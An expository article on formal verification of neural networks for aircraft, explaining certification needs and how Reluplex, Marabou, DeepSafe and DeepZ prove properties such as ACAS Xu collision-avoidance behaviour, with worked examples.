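# Verifying whole neural networks from their internals, and the obstacles to doing so for large aerospace models

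## What it means to verify a neural network on an aircraft

Neural network verification is the field of computer science that tries to establish how a trained network behaves on every input of a given kind, including inputs nobody has tried. Many of its test cases come from aviation, such as networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, estimate how long a mechanical part will last, or find a runway in a camera image. Regulators must approve aircraft systems, and they want evidence that dangerous failures are extremely rare.

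Some methods verify a neural network by calculating from the numbers inside it. Researchers disagree about whether these methods can handle the large vision networks that aircraft builders now want to use in flight.

### Inside a network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a sequence of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. The output is called the neuron's activation for that input. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5 receives the inputs 1 and 3. The sum is 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the neuron outputs 0. For the inputs 3 and 1, the sum is 6 − 1 + 0.5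 = 5.5, so it outputs 5.5.

In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) write a whole layer as zᵢ = σ(Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where zᵢ₋₁ is the list of activations from the previous layer, Wᵢ is the table of weights, bᵢ is the list of biases and σ is the activation function. The network applies these layers one after another.

Engineers choose a neural network's architecture, which includes the number and width of its layers, how they connect and which activation functions they use. A training procedure then adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a large collection of examples. White-box access means being able to read a network's weights, layer structure or activations. Black-box testing uses only the outputs the network gives to chosen inputs.

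### Properties, proofs and tests

Verification needs a precise claim, called a property. A property has the form "for every input x in a set X, the network's output f(x) lies in a set Y". For a collision-avoidance network, one property might be that it never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and straight ahead.

The avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace has contributed more mundane examples to VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers. Its networks estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists three kinds of property for them. Robustness properties perturb between 2 and 16 of the inputs by 5 to 40 per cent, monotonicity properties shift readings by 5 to 20 per cent in one direction,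 and "if-then" properties require the estimate to fall in an expected range whenever certain inputs fall in specified ranges.

A network is locally robust at an input x₀ if no change to x₀ of size at most ε changes its answer. The input set X is then a small ball containing every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, and Y contains every output in which the correct label still has the highest score. For example, a landing-camera network that recognises a runway in one photograph must still recognise it after any change of at most one brightness step to each pixel, which is ε = 1/255 if brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. Robustness is called local because the proof covers only that photograph and its near neighbours, not the next photograph.

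A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved actually holds. If a sound verifier proves a property of the collision-avoidance network, no encounter in the input set violates that property. A complete verifier, given enough time, always determines whether the property holds, so an engineer gets either a proof or an actual encounter in which the network gives the wrong advice. Many verifiers are sound but not complete, and sometimes return "unknown".

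A verifier usually returns "unknown" because it over-approximates. Suppose a network that estimates height above the runway is never wrong by more than 8 feet, and the requirement allows 10. Computing the exact worst case may take a lot of computation, so the verifier computes a simpler set that is certain to contain every possible error. If the largest error in that set is 9 feet, the verifier has proved that the network meets the requirement. If it is 11 feet, the verifier returns "unknown" even though the network meets the requirement, because the excess could be a real error or a result of the approximation.

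Some tools work in both modes. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, computes over-approximations that are always sound. According to its developers' entry in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), it is also complete for ReLU networks "given enough time", a condition that puts no limit on the time needed.

A verifier whose method is sound on paper can still give wrong answers, because its code can have bugs. The VNN-COMP organisers take this risk seriously enough to deduct 150 points for a wrong answer, while a correct one earns 10. Ladner and colleagues also describe a set of test problems designed solely to expose verifier errors, built from logic formulas whose answers are known in advance.

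A test runs the network on one input and checks the output. A failed test gives a counterexample, which proves that the property is false, but a passed test shows only that the property holds for that input. Even for a network with five inputs, testing every combination of a hundred values per input takes ten billion runs and leaves the values in between untested. SobolBox, a competition entry, treats the network as a black box, samples inputs, and concentrates its search near the extremes of the outputs. When it finds no violation, it may report that the property holds, an answer its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound".

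The distinction between white-box and black-box tools is separate from the one between proof and testing, because a white-box tool can do either. Access to the internals makes a general proof possible, since a function known only at finitely many points could do anything between them. But a testing tool can use the internals too, for instance to find neurons its tests have not yet activated, and its result is still a collection of tests.

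### What certification asks for

Aircraft certification starts from the harm a failure could do. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart, EASA, accept a process in which the applicant lists each system's functions, identifies how each could fail, and grades every failure by severity. The grade limits how often the failure may happen and sets a development assurance level, which determines how rigorous the engineering process must be.

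*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) works through an example for a runway detector. Durand and Dubois were then at Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft, and Moss was a doctoral student at Stanford. The example limits the probability of failure per approach to a runway, because the detector runs only during approach. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the general guidance for large transport aeroplanes, instead uses an average probability per flight hour.

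| Severity | Typical effect | Assurance level | Ceiling per approach (Durand and colleagues) | Ceiling per flight hour (FAA, order of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | C | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | B | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | A | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

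The last two columns are not interchangeable, even where the numbers match. In the Xwing example, failing to detect the runway is classed as a major failure, so the network is allowed to miss it on one approach in ten thousand. The failure is not classed as more severe because the network does not fly the aircraft, and other software checks its output for geometric consistency and compares it with satellite navigation and the instrument landing system.

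If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, the trials support, at 95 per cent confidence, a failure probability below roughly 3/n. Showing by testing that a system meets the 10⁻⁴ ceiling therefore requires about 30,000 approaches without a failure, and the 10⁻⁹ ceiling requires about three billion. Under the FAA guidance, meeting these ceilings gives some evidence of compliance but not necessarily enough.

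The rest of the evidence comes from how engineers build the software. The central idea of DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, is traceability. For each requirement, engineers must be able to point to the lines of code that implement it, the tests that check that code, and the results of those tests. They must also be able to trace each line of code back to a requirement, which ensures that the aircraft carries no code without one.

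Learned weights do not fit this scheme. The code that runs a network is short and generic, mostly multiplication and addition, and the same code could recognise runways or road signs. The weights determine what the network does, and Durand and colleagues give several reasons why nobody can trace them to requirements. There are often millions of weights, and different inputs activate different subsets, so nobody can follow the effect of any single weight on the output. The weights come from training data instead of physics or a specification, so an engineer would have to trace the data as well. The intermediate layers also form representations that people cannot readily interpret.

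Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that test results cannot completely fill this gap, because DO-178C holds that testing alone cannot show the absence of errors. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues argue in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* that networks used to compress data for aircraft computers cannot be certified unless somebody can exhaustively verify that they are safe. Durand and colleagues disagree and propose estimating the failure probability from outside the network by sampling the operational domain, which is the range of distances, weather, runways and light in which the system is meant to work. EASA has begun to issue guidance for learned components.

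### How large the networks are

The standard example in this field is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers trained 45 small networks to replace a lookup table that took up too much memory. According to *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), each network takes five inputs: the distance and angle to the other aircraft, the other aircraft's heading, and the two speeds. It has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers of 50, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. Each network therefore has 13,305 weights and biases, with 300 in the first layer, 2,550 in each of the next five, and 255 in the output layer.

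A runway detector is much larger. The Xwing model starts from Keypoint R-CNN, an architecture that draws a box around an object and marks points on it, here the four corners of the runway. The stock version in the PyTorch software library, *keypointrcnn_resnet50_fpn*, has 59,137,258 parameters, over four thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The Xwing version will differ slightly because it marks different points.

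| Network | Input values | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, each of 45 networks | 5 | about 13,000 |
| Collins Aerospace component-life networks | 400 to 800 | 60,000 to 262,000 |
| Collins Aerospace image network | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Keypoint R-CNN, stock version | varies with image size | 59 million |
| VGG-16, a general image classifier | about 150,000 | 138 million |

Apart from the Keypoint R-CNN row, these figures come from the problem sets that Ladner and colleagues describe. The Collins image network has far fewer parameters than VGG-16 but takes eight times as many input numbers, about as many as a 640 by 640 colour picture contains. Whether the number of parameters or the number of inputs matters more for a verifier depends on the method and the property. For example, a property may allow only one pixel of a large image to vary, or all of them.

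### "And are thus not scalable"

In October 2023, Durand and colleagues briefly reviewed six existing tools (Reluplex, Marabou, DeepTest, DeepZ, DeepSafe and DeepHunter) and wrote that all six "require knowledge of the model activations or architecture and are thus not scalable". They acknowledged that some of these approaches had succeeded on ACAS Xu. But they were concerned with the models that companies such as Xwing want to fly, and they chose to treat those models as black boxes.

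The list mixes two kinds of tool. Reluplex, Marabou, DeepSafe and DeepZ aim to prove properties over whole sets of inputs, while DeepTest and DeepHunter generate test inputs and look for failures, without offering proofs. Liu and colleagues make this distinction in their survey, which covers Reluplex and Marabou as sound verifiers and explicitly excludes methods that generate test cases. All six tools have white-box access, and the word "thus" implies that this access is why they fail to scale.

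"Scalable" is harder to define because it has at least four meanings here. It can refer to computing time. The original ACAS Xu proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. It can also refer to the tightness of the result, since a method may process a huge network in seconds but return a range too wide to be useful, such as a height error of "at most 11,000 feet". A third meaning is the range of architectures a tool supports. Just before the disputed sentence, Durand and colleagues criticise another group of verifiers as slow and limited to small feed-forward networks with ReLU activations. The fourth is the labour each model requires. Elsewhere in the paper, they argue that certifying architectures one by one is hopeless because there are too many, they change quickly, and every applicant customises its own.

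A tool can do well on one of these and badly on another, so each needs its own evidence. Computing time can be measured on networks of increasing size, and tightness by the share of true properties that a method proves. The range of architectures depends on which layers and activation functions a tool accepts, and labour is the work an engineer must do before the tool will run on a new model.

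## The case for exact proof: Reluplex, Marabou and DeepSafe

The ACAS Xu lookup table takes up more than two gigabytes, and the 45 networks that can replace it need less than three megabytes. Earlier certification work on the system relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue in *Reluplex* that simulation is not enough for the networks. They wanted a guarantee that "there are no irregularities hiding between the discrete points". Two of the five authors, Julian and Kochenderfer, had also worked on the networks.

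A trained network is a fixed formula, because its weights no longer change. A claim such as "the network never advises 'clear of conflict' in this kind of encounter" is therefore a mathematical statement that a computer can, in principle, prove or disprove.

In *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) admit that the state of the art "is limited to small systems" and set a target of thousands of neurons or more. To reach it, they propose building solvers specifically for neural networks and designing networks that are easier to verify. An engineer might accept a smaller network with somewhat lower accuracy, choose ReLUs over smoother activation functions, or store the weights at lower precision. In early experiments, networks with many narrow layers were generally easier to verify than networks with a few wide ones. Splitting one network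 into a family of small ones also helps, and the ACAS Xu developers had already done that because of hardware constraints.

This second proposal depends on the aircraft builder's design choices. A company that starts from a standard vision architecture with 59 million parameters, as Xwing did, has made those choices for reasons other than verification.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

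Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Its two hidden neurons compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its output y is their sum.

Over this input set, both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ range from −2 to 2, so each neuron's input can be positive, which makes the neuron active, or negative, which makes it inactive. A neuron that can be in either state is called unstable. Two unstable neurons give four combinations of states, and within each combination the whole network is a linear function.

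| Active neurons | Where this happens | Output y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 0 to 2 |
| First only | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 0 to 2 |
| Second only | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | x₁ − x₂ | 0 to 2 |
| Neither | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ranges are easy to check, because a linear function on a region with straight edges takes its largest and smallest values at the corners. When both neurons are active, the region is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), where the output is 0, 2 and 2 respectively. Together, the four cases give an exact output range of [0, 2]. Approximate methods need less computation but give a wider range for this network.

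This procedure works for any ReLU network, but the number of cases doubles with each unstable neuron. If all 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network were unstable, there would be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete and expected poor performance in the worst case, but they hoped a solver could skip nearly all of the cases on real networks.

### How Reluplex searches

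Reluplex proves a property by searching for a violation. To prove that an output y always stays below 2.5, it searches for an allowed input that makes y equal to 2.5 or more. If no such input exists, the property holds, and if one does, Reluplex returns it as a counterexample.

The search extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex gives every variable a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound. The equations between variables stay true throughout, but a variable may lie outside its bounds. At each step, the algorithm moves one such variable back inside and adjusts others to keep the equations true. This may push another variable out of bounds, which a later step must fix. Simplex stops when every variable is within its bounds, or when one is outside and none of the variables that determine it can move in the direction needed to bring it back, which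 means no solution exists.

Simplex cannot handle a ReLU, because a ReLU is not linear. One workaround is to list all the combinations of active and inactive ReLUs in advance and run simplex on each. Reluplex avoids this by giving each neuron two variables, b for its weighted input sum and f for its activation. Linear equations built from the weights connect the f variables of one layer to the b variables of the next. Reluplex treats f = ReLU(b) as an additional constraint that the current values may temporarily violate.

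Suppose the question is whether the output of the two-neuron network can reach 1.5. One possible run goes as follows:

1. All variables start at 0, so y is too low. Reluplex raises f₁ to 1.5, which brings y to 1.5.
2. Now f₁ is 1.5 while b₁ is still 0, which violates the ReLU rule. Reluplex repairs this by raising b₁ to 1.5.
3. Because b₁ = x₁ + x₂, this pushes x₁ up to 1.5, above its limit of 1. Reluplex brings x₁ back to 1 and raises x₂ to 0.5.
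4. These inputs make b₂ = 0.5 while f₂ is 0, another violation. Reluplex sets f₂ to 0.5, which lifts y to 2.

Every constraint now holds, and the input (1, 0.5) produces an output of 2. The search found this solution without having to check the four cases separately.

Each repair can also break another constraint, so the search might never end without a limit on repairs. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each neuron and splits the problem in two when the count reaches five. One branch assumes that the neuron is active and the other that it is inactive, so the neuron is linear in both. Katz and colleagues chose five because it worked well in their experiments.

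Reluplex can also avoid splits by tightening the bounds on its variables during the search. In the example above, neither activation can exceed 2, so each must be at least 0.5 for their sum, y, to reach 2.5. Both outputs are then positive, so both neurons are active and the network reduces to y = 2x₁. Since x₁ is at most 1, y cannot reach 2.5, and Reluplex has proved the property by checking only one of the four cases.

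On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 per cent of the neurons tightened the bounds enough to determine whether each of the others was active or inactive. Reluplex also traces contradictions to the splits that caused them. If it has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that follows from the fifth, it can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth at once instead of exploring their alternatives.

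### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties with exact numerical limits and checked each on one to 45 networks. An ACAS Xu network scores each advisory, and the one with the lowest score is chosen.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time for finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 110 hours |
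| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proved | 8 hours |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
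| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": same again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby, previous advice "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

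In total, the 171 checks produced 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and 5 timeouts. The checks that finished took about ten days of computing. The deepest chain of nested splits for any property was 69, far below the 300 neurons in each network, so the strategy of skipping cases worked in these checks. On eight simpler questions with a four-hour limit, Reluplex answered all eight, the commercial optimiser Gurobi answered three, and none of the four general-purpose logic solvers answered more than two.

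Reluplex took much longer on larger input regions. Property 3 covers a small part of the possible encounters, with the intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and took 11 minutes per network on average. Property 7 allows any distance up to 60,760 feet, any angle and heading, and nearly any speed, and Reluplex did not finish checking it on the single network that Katz and colleagues tried. They saw the same pattern when checking local robustness around five arbitrary input points. For one point, it took six seconds to prove that changing each input value by up to 0.01 could not alter the advice, and four hours to prove it for changes of up to 0.1.

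The counterexamples revealed less than their number suggests. The 35 networks that failed property 2 turned out to be behaving acceptably. They are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they can rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away, and the property did not account for this. Property 8 did expose a real disagreement between a network and the original table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining, but simulations had already shown the same discrepancy. Simulation could not have supplied the 130 proofs, though the usefulness of each proof depends on how well its property was chosen and specified.

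Katz and colleagues proved that the algorithm is sound and complete, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic. Their program used floating-point numbers because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues say these checks increase confidence but do not guarantee soundness.

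### From Reluplex to Marabou

Marabou, released in 2019, began as a complete rewrite of Reluplex. Reluplex passed its linear constraints to an external solver, and constantly translating between the two slowed it down, so Marabou has its own simplex engine. It also accepts convolutional layers and other activation functions made of straight pieces, such as the maximum of several numbers.

Marabou stores the network's layer structure, which lets it express the bounds on a hidden neuron directly in terms of the network's inputs, whereas Reluplex tightened bounds one equation at a time. If a problem takes too long, Marabou can also split the input region and solve the pieces in parallel on many processors. With 64 processor cores, the 2019 version solved each of 180 ACAS Xu problems within two hours.

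*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that has replaced Reluplex with DeepSoI as its default procedure. DeepSoI adds up the ReLU violations into a single cost, instead of repairing them one by one, and searches for values that bring the cost to zero, which give a real input. If it has to split, it chooses the neuron with the largest effect on the cost. At every new branch, Marabou 2.0 also runs DeepPoly, an approximate bound propagation method, and it doesn't need to split any neuron that DeepPoly shows to be always active or always inactive. The tool's speed therefore depends partly on approximation, though its answers are still exact.

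Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 of 745 problems from four applications, and at least ten times as fast on 263. Its typical peak memory use fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. It came second overall in VNN-COMP 2023 and first among the tools that run without graphics chips.

Proof certificates, which address the rounding problem in Reluplex, may be Marabou's most important addition for certification. When Marabou reports that no violation exists, it can output a record that a separate program can check without trusting the search. For each branch of the search, the record shows how to combine the network's equations into a single equation that the bounds contradict. In the two-neuron example, that equation is y − 2x₁ = 0. If y is at least 2.5 and x₁ is at most 1, the left side is at least 0.5, so the equation cannot hold.

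Marabou produced certificates for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu problems, with over 1.46 million final branches in total. Marabou's own checker confirmed more than 99.99 per cent of these branches, and a trusted general solver confirmed the rest. A false property needs no certificate, because anyone can run the network on the counterexample. In 2024 the certificates worked with only some of Marabou's features, which did not include parallel solving.

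Wu and colleagues also describe how researchers used Marabou to check whether a robot's navigation network could send the robot round in an endless loop. Marabou's exact search found loops in cases where gradient-based searches found none, and researchers have since observed such loops on real robots.

The original algorithm still has descendants of its own. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies the approach to convolutional networks, the kind that many image systems use.

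### DeepSafe: finding regions worth proving

Reluplex and Marabou need somebody to supply the property they check. The ACAS Xu developers could write down ten properties because distance, angle and speed mean something to an engineer, but nobody can specify which combinations of pixels make a runway. Checking local robustness avoids this difficulty, though somebody still has to choose the inputs and how large a change the network should tolerate around each.

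*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) uses labelled data to choose the regions. It starts with k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts points into k groups by assigning each point to the nearest of k centres. At first, k is the number of labels, which for ACAS Xu is the five advisories. The algorithm then runs again inside any group that contains more than one label, until every group has a single label.

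Gopinath and colleagues turn each cluster into a region around its centre, with a radius equal to the average distance of the cluster's points from the centre. Using the distance to the farthest point would give a larger region, but the edge of a cluster often has little data, and the correct label may change there. They also set aside clusters whose points are thinly spread, and assume that every input in each remaining region should have the same label as the known points.

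DeepSafe then asks Reluplex one question for each rival label. For a region with centre c, radius r and label l, and a rival label l′, the question is whether any input x satisfies

‖x − c‖ ≤ r and score(x, l′) ≥ score(x, l),

where a higher score means a stronger preference. (For ACAS Xu the inequality runs the other way, since the lowest score wins.) If the answer is no for every rival, the network gives the same label throughout the region. If it is no for only some rivals, DeepSafe still has a partial guarantee, which Gopinath and colleagues call targeted robustness. In their example, a car might safely mistake a green traffic light for yellow, but must never mistake red for green.

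They tried this on one ACAS Xu network, using 2,662,704 labelled inputs. Clustering produced 7,100 groups with more than one point and 146 with a single point. They gave Reluplex the 40 densest, with a limit of 12 hours each:

| Outcome | Regions |
|---|---|
| Proved safe against every rival label | 18 |
| Proved safe against some labels, timeout on the others | 9 |
| Timeout without any result | 3 |
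| Counterexample found | 6 |

These add up to 36, and the paper does not account for the other four.

Gopinath and colleagues consulted the network's developers about the six regions with counterexamples. The developers considered a counterexample valid only if its intruder heading and both aircraft speeds matched those of nearby inputs that the network classified correctly. The researchers therefore narrowed each region to slices where those three values were fixed and only distance and angle varied, then ran Reluplex again. Two of the six regions now had no counterexamples, and the developers regarded those in the other four as borderline cases of little importance.

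The results on images were much worse. Gopinath and colleagues tested the ten densest clusters from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits stored as 784-pixel images, and could not prove any of them safe. In eight clusters, Reluplex found a counterexample for every rival digit, and in the other two it found one for every rival but one. The property was false because altering an image slightly changed how the network ranked the digits, so a better solver would only have reached the same answer sooner.

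*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) reported 177 ACAS Xu regions with at least a partial guarantee. The network was safe against every wrong label in 125 of these regions and only against particular wrong labels in the other 52. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) uses DeepSafe as an example of formal verification, citing regions in which the aircraft network always returns "weak left".

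### What the tools read

Reluplex builds its proof from every weight and bias, the connections between layers and the type of activation function. In the two-neuron example, the equation b₁ = x₁ + x₂ comes directly from the first neuron's weights. Somebody who could only run the network would have a list of inputs and outputs, but no equations in which simplex could find a contradiction. Reluplex does not need recordings of the network's activations, because it treats each activation as an unknown and solves for it.

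Marabou needs the same information, which it usually reads from a file in the standard ONNX format. For each layer, Marabou stores the weights and which layers feed into it. An engineer can also enter a network as a set of equations, from which Marabou tries to reconstruct the layers. If it can't, it can still search, but without the bound propagation that depends on those layers.

DeepSafe's clustering step uses only inputs and labels, and Gopinath and colleagues describe it as black-box and applicable to many architectures. Only the proof step needs the weights, because it calls Reluplex. They also suggest that engineers could test inside the regions instead of running the proof, which would scale better but give up the guarantee.

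### The space between the regions

A DeepSafe proof applies only inside its region. In the first experiment, Gopinath and colleagues fully proved 18 regions out of more than 7,000 clusters. They chose the densest clusters and never checked the sparse ones, the single points or the space between clusters.

The proved regions are also smaller than the clusters they came from. For ACAS Xu, the researchers built clusters using straight-line distance, but Reluplex cannot express the squares this involves, so they used Manhattan distance, the sum of the differences in each input, for the proofs. A region of the same radius is then a diamond inside the original ball, and in five dimensions it fills only about 5 per cent of the ball's volume.

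Păsăreanu and colleagues describe one proved region in full. Every input within a Manhattan distance of 0.28 from the point (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33) receives the advice "clear of conflict". If each input's range has length one on this scale, the region covers at most 0.05 per cent of the input space. Even 177 regions of that size without overlap would cover only about 8 per cent. The real regions differ in size, so this is a rough illustration, but it suggests how much of the input space can remain unproved even for a network with only five inputs.

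Some of the gap is unavoidable, because the advice has to change somewhere between "weak left" and "clear of conflict". Near that boundary, a small change in the input should alter the answer. The assumption behind the regions can also fail. If the data are unrepresentative, a cluster may have the same wrong label that the network gives, and DeepSafe will then report the region as safe.

Păsăreanu and colleagues propose a monitor that would check during flight whether each input lies in a proved region and trigger a fail-safe action if it does not. This makes the guarantee usable, but if the proved regions cover little of the operational domain, the aircraft would be in fail-safe mode much of the time.

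Irfan, Julian and colleagues took a related approach with Marabou in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*. They worked on 45 prototype networks, each with 150 hidden neurons. They grouped neighbouring training points with the same label into boxes. When Marabou found a counterexample in a box, they divided the box and checked the pieces, down to a minimum size. They could therefore measure what share of each box was robust, whereas DeepSafe would have recorded a failure. Their boxes also left gaps, some of which were not near any boundary between advisories, and they sampled only about 1 per cent of the boxes.

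They found that the networks were not robust everywhere. They then modelled the aircraft's motion together with the network's advice over a whole encounter, and showed that a drone that follows the advice still avoids a collision under their assumptions about how the aircraft move.

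## The case for approximate proof: DeepZ

Reluplex needed about ten days of computing for networks of 300 neurons, because an exact verifier has to keep splitting the problem until it has an answer for every case. In 2018, a group at ETH Zurich presented verifiers that don't need to split it. These verifiers enclose all the values a layer's neurons can take in one simple shape, push that shape through the layers once, and check whether the final shape lies inside the permitted outputs. If it does, the property holds. Otherwise the verifier returns "unknown", so the method is sound but not complete.

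The idea comes from abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing ordinary programs. It requires a family of shapes, such as boxes, and a rule for each operation in the program. Each rule takes a shape that contains every possible input to the operation and returns one that contains every possible output. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) gives such rules for neural networks, including convolutional ones, and presents its tool as the first sound and scalable analyser for deep networks. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) notes that networks differ from ordinary programs mainly in having no loops, allocating no memory and operating on huge tables of numbers.

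### What a box forgets

The simplest shape is a box, which keeps a separate range for each neuron. In the two-neuron network from the previous section, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each range from −2 to 2. After the ReLU, each activation ranges from 0 to 2, so the box gives their sum y a range of 0 to 4, while the true range is 0 to 2. Computing the bounds takes about as much work as running the network twice, once for the lower bounds and once for the upper.

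The error arises because the box treats the two neurons as independent. For y to reach 4, both activations must be 2. The first is 2 only when x₂ = 1, and the second only when x₂ = −1, so no input makes both 2. Lemesle and colleagues give a smaller example, in which x lies between −1 and 1. The difference x − x is always 0, but box arithmetic subtracts one range from the other and returns −2 to 2. Neurons in a layer usually take input from many of the same earlier neurons, so their values are related, and a box loses these relations at every layer.

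### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps many of these relations. It writes each neuron's value as a centre plus weighted error terms,

x = α₀ + α₁ε₁ + α₂ε₂ + … + αₚεₚ,

where each εᵢ can be anything from −1 to 1, and different neurons can share the same error terms. (With a subscript, ε is an error term. Without one, it is still the size of a perturbation.) The largest possible value of x is the centre plus the sizes of all the weights, and the smallest is the centre minus them.

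*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the example of the pair (2 + ε₁, 3 + ε₁ + ε₂). The first number ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 1 to 5. Because both contain ε₁, they rise and fall together, and the possible pairs form a parallelogram with corners (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 3) and (3, 5). Its area is 4, while a box with the same ranges has an area of 8. Further error terms can add more pairs of parallel sides. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) describes a zonotope in general as the "shadow" of a higher-dimensional cube with one dimension for each error term.

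The input set for local robustness is already a zonotope. Each pixel equals its original brightness plus ε times its own error term, so a 784-pixel digit starts with 784 error terms.

Weighted sums map a zonotope exactly, because they only rescale and add the coefficients. If x = 1 + 2ε₁ + 3ε₂ and z = ε₁ + ε₂, then 3x + 2z = 3 + 8ε₁ + 11ε₂. A layer with weights W and biases b maps a zonotope with centre c and coefficient table G to one with centre Wc + b and coefficient table WG. Convolutions are weighted sums too, and a residual connection adds the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one, so both are also exact.

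Shared error terms also help at the output. Suppose a runway detector's score for "runway" is 5 + 3ε₁ and its score for "no runway" is 3 + 3ε₁ + 0.5ε₂. The separate ranges, 2 to 8 and −0.5 to 6.5, overlap, so a box could not prove that "runway" wins. But the difference between the scores is 2 − 0.5ε₂, which never falls below 1.5, so "runway" always scores higher.

### The ReLU step

Let l and u be the lower and upper bounds on a neuron's weighted sum x. If l is at least 0, the ReLU outputs x unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it outputs 0. A zonotope can represent both cases exactly. If l is below 0 and u is above 0, the neuron is unstable. The ReLU then bends within the neuron's range, and no zonotope can represent that bend exactly.

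AI2 handled unstable neurons with a general-purpose operation called a join, which replaces two zonotopes with one that contains both. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, found this slow and imprecise. Their tool, DeepZ, has a rule designed for the ReLU.

The rule encloses the graph of the ReLU between l and u in a parallelogram with two vertical sides and two sides of slope λ. The parallelogram must be tall enough to cover the gap between ReLU(x) and the line λx. For λ between 0 and 1, this gap is −λl at x = l, zero at x = 0, and (1 − λ)u at x = u. The gap is linear on either side of zero, so it is largest at l or u. The height is therefore the larger of −λl and (1 − λ)u, and the area is this height times the width, u − l.

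Increasing λ raises the first of these two numbers and lowers the second, so the area is smallest where they are equal:

−λl = (1 − λ)u, which gives λ = u/(u − l).

The height is then −ul/(u − l). Half of it lifts the centre line above λx, and the other half is the size of a new error term, which belongs to this neuron alone:

y = λx + μ + μ·ε_new, with μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

The term λx keeps all the old error terms, scaled by λ, so the output still depends on the input. A box corresponds to λ = 0 and loses this dependence. For l = −2 and u = 2, the best slope is one half and the parallelogram has a height of 1, compared with 2 for the box. A neuron whose input range barely crosses zero adds very little error. With l = −0.1 and u = 3, the height is about 0.1, compared with 3 for the box.

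The rule minimises the area for one neuron at a time. Singh and colleagues also considered minimising the volume of the whole zonotope, but rejected this because it would take too much computation. Albarghouthi adds that zonotopes allow infinitely many sound rules for the same activation function, and that it is hard to predict which will work well in practice.

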